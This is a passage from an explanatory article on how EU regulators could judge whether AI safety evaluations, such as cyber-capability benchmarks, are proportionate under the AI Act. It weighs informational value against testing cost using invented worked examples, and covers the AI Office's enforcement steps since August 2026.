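The result depends on the minimum from the suitability step. If that minimum were 25, the short version of HonestCyberEval would be unsuitable and the long version unnecessary, so the regulator couldn't require this benchmark. The frontier also depends on the model, because once a model solves every task in a benchmark, longer runs cost more but add little information.

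Balancing means choosing a point on the frontier. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues don't choose a point, because that would take evidence about a particular model and its use.

### Can informational value be a single number?

Mougan and colleagues argue that a single score can't divide AI safety testing budgets and compute among projects. One test may be more realistic while another gives more reliable statistics, and both results come with measurement error. They want researchers to develop a set of metrics for these different dimensions. When the evidence doesn't settle the comparison between tests, someone has to judge whether the remaining differences matter for the risk in question.

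Their frontier, however, has only one axis for effectiveness. To place a test on it, a regulator must already have decided how to trade realism against rigour. Take two invented tests:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 8 | 5 |
| Rigour | 4 | 8 |
| Burden | €60,000 | €50,000 |
| Effectiveness, equal weights | 6 | 6.5 |
| Effectiveness, realism counts double | 6.7 | 6 |

With equal weights, B is both cheaper and more effective than A, so a regulator is not allowed to require A. If realism counts double, A is more effective and becomes a legitimate choice. A overtakes B when realism gets more than 57% of the weight.

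The regulator could keep the dimensions separate and reject a test only if another is at least as good on every dimension and less burdensome. But then the necessity step would reject few tests. If ten tests had random, unrelated values for effectiveness and burden, about three would remain on average. With four separate criteria plus burden, about eight would remain. In practice, better tests tend to be more burdensome, so even fewer would be rejected.

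So the method needs some ranking of tests by effectiveness, but not a universal formula. For the necessity step, experts only have to agree that one test is at least as informative about a given risk as another. They don't have to say how much more informative it is, and they can rank the tests differently for another risk. Composite scores like Canada's questionnaire require more, because every point has to mean the same thing.

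A regulator needs more than a ranking of tests, because it has to decide whether an improvement is worth its price. In the invented cyber example, choosing the short version of CyberGym over the short version of BountyBench costs €70,000 more for 25 more points, or €2,800 per point. Refusing the long version of CyberGym means turning down another 10 points for another €200,000, or €20,000 per point. If the 100-point scale is meaningful, the regulator has in effect valued a point at between €2,800 and €20,000.

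Judging two tests equally informative can also favour one side. Mougan and colleagues say that if the differences in informational value are negligible, only the least burdensome test is necessary. A regulator who treated tests as equal whenever the evidence couldn't separate them would always choose the least burdensome one, so companies would benefit from poor evidence. Canada's questionnaire has the same fault when it gives unknown answers the lowest score. The precautionary principle favours the opposite choice, but it doesn't set how large an unproven advantage must be to justify a more burdensome test.

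### Honest reasons and predictable rules

Stating the remaining value judgement openly is more honest than hiding it in a score's weights. A company that has to run CyberGym can then ask why the regulator considered a cheaper test too unrealistic, and outside experts can check the answer.

The drawback is that companies can't work out in advance what they will have to do. A company planning a training run can calculate whether it will exceed 10²⁵ operations, but it can't predict whether an official will consider BountyBench sufficient a year later. Going to court may not help much, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 1991 case that the Commission must have room for its own appraisal when a procedure involves complex technical evaluations. Mougan and colleagues cite later judgments to the same effect.

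Unpredictability can also weaken testing. Proportionality protects companies from excessive demands, so a company that prefers a cheap test has a reason to argue that the expensive one adds little. The company also knows more about the model than the regulator does, and the public, which would benefit from a stricter test, is unlikely to hear about the discussion. If the AI Office has few staff and the criteria are vague, the company's choice may often go unchallenged.

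Published decisions would solve part of this problem. If the AI Office explained which tests it accepted for which models, and at roughly what cost, companies could predict the next decision and critics could look for inconsistencies. In the invented example, a regulator that had valued a point at no more than €20,000 would need to explain why it later demanded a test at €50,000 per point for a similar risk. Fixed minimums, such as the Code's 20 business days, also help if the regulator can depart from them by giving reasons.

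The information needed to weigh a test's value against its burden is missing for now. Mougan and colleagues call for research on minimum informational value, on when two tests are equally effective and on less burdensome ways to get the same information. They also ask evaluation developers to document each test's effectiveness and burden and compare them with those of other tests. Anyone who publishes a benchmark could at least report what a full run costs, how long setup takes and what access the benchmark requires.

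### One risk at a time

The frontier compares tests for the same risk. It can show that one hacking test provides more information than another for the same money, but not whether the next €100,000 should go to hacking tests or biology tests, because the two frontiers measure information about different harms.

Balancing accounts for the size of the harm, so it permits more burdensome tests for worse risks. But a regulator could find a €100,000 hacking test and a €100,000 biology test both proportionate, and a tester with only €100,000 would still have to choose. Choosing would require a common unit, such as expected loss, and an estimate of how much each test would improve a decision. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, which built the expected-loss models of cyberattacks, is one of Mougan's co-authors. The two approaches are compatible because the expected-loss models compare scenarios, while the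 proportionality test compares ways of investigating one of them.

The Code largely avoids the choice between risks by requiring companies to assess all four. A company can't skip assessing manipulation because biological risk seems more important, or use a small budget that it set itself as an excuse. The Code's Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people responsible for managing risk appropriate staff, money, information and compute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this duty using proportionality and the principle that a rule should have practical effect, but it focuses on who is responsible for what and covers resources in less depth.

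This approach makes sense for a company with billions in revenue. It works less well for outside evaluators and the AI Office, whose staff and time don't grow when another model passes the threshold. The chairs of the drafting groups wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even a unit of that size would have to decide which company's tests to check first, and finding that every test is proportionate wouldn't determine the order.

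### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026), or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq also reports that one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

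In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests alone don't mean that any company broke the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it was also guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. This guidance could become the first practical answer to how much testing is enough, but the Commission doesn't seem to have published a decision applying the three steps to a particular evaluation.

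Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, may be a harder case. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. These evaluations can give outsiders far better information than a few days with a capped access point, but they are also among the most intrusive forms of testing. To require them under the proportionality test, the AI Office would have to show that no less intrusive evaluation is as effective, and that the extra information justifies placing outsiders inside the company.
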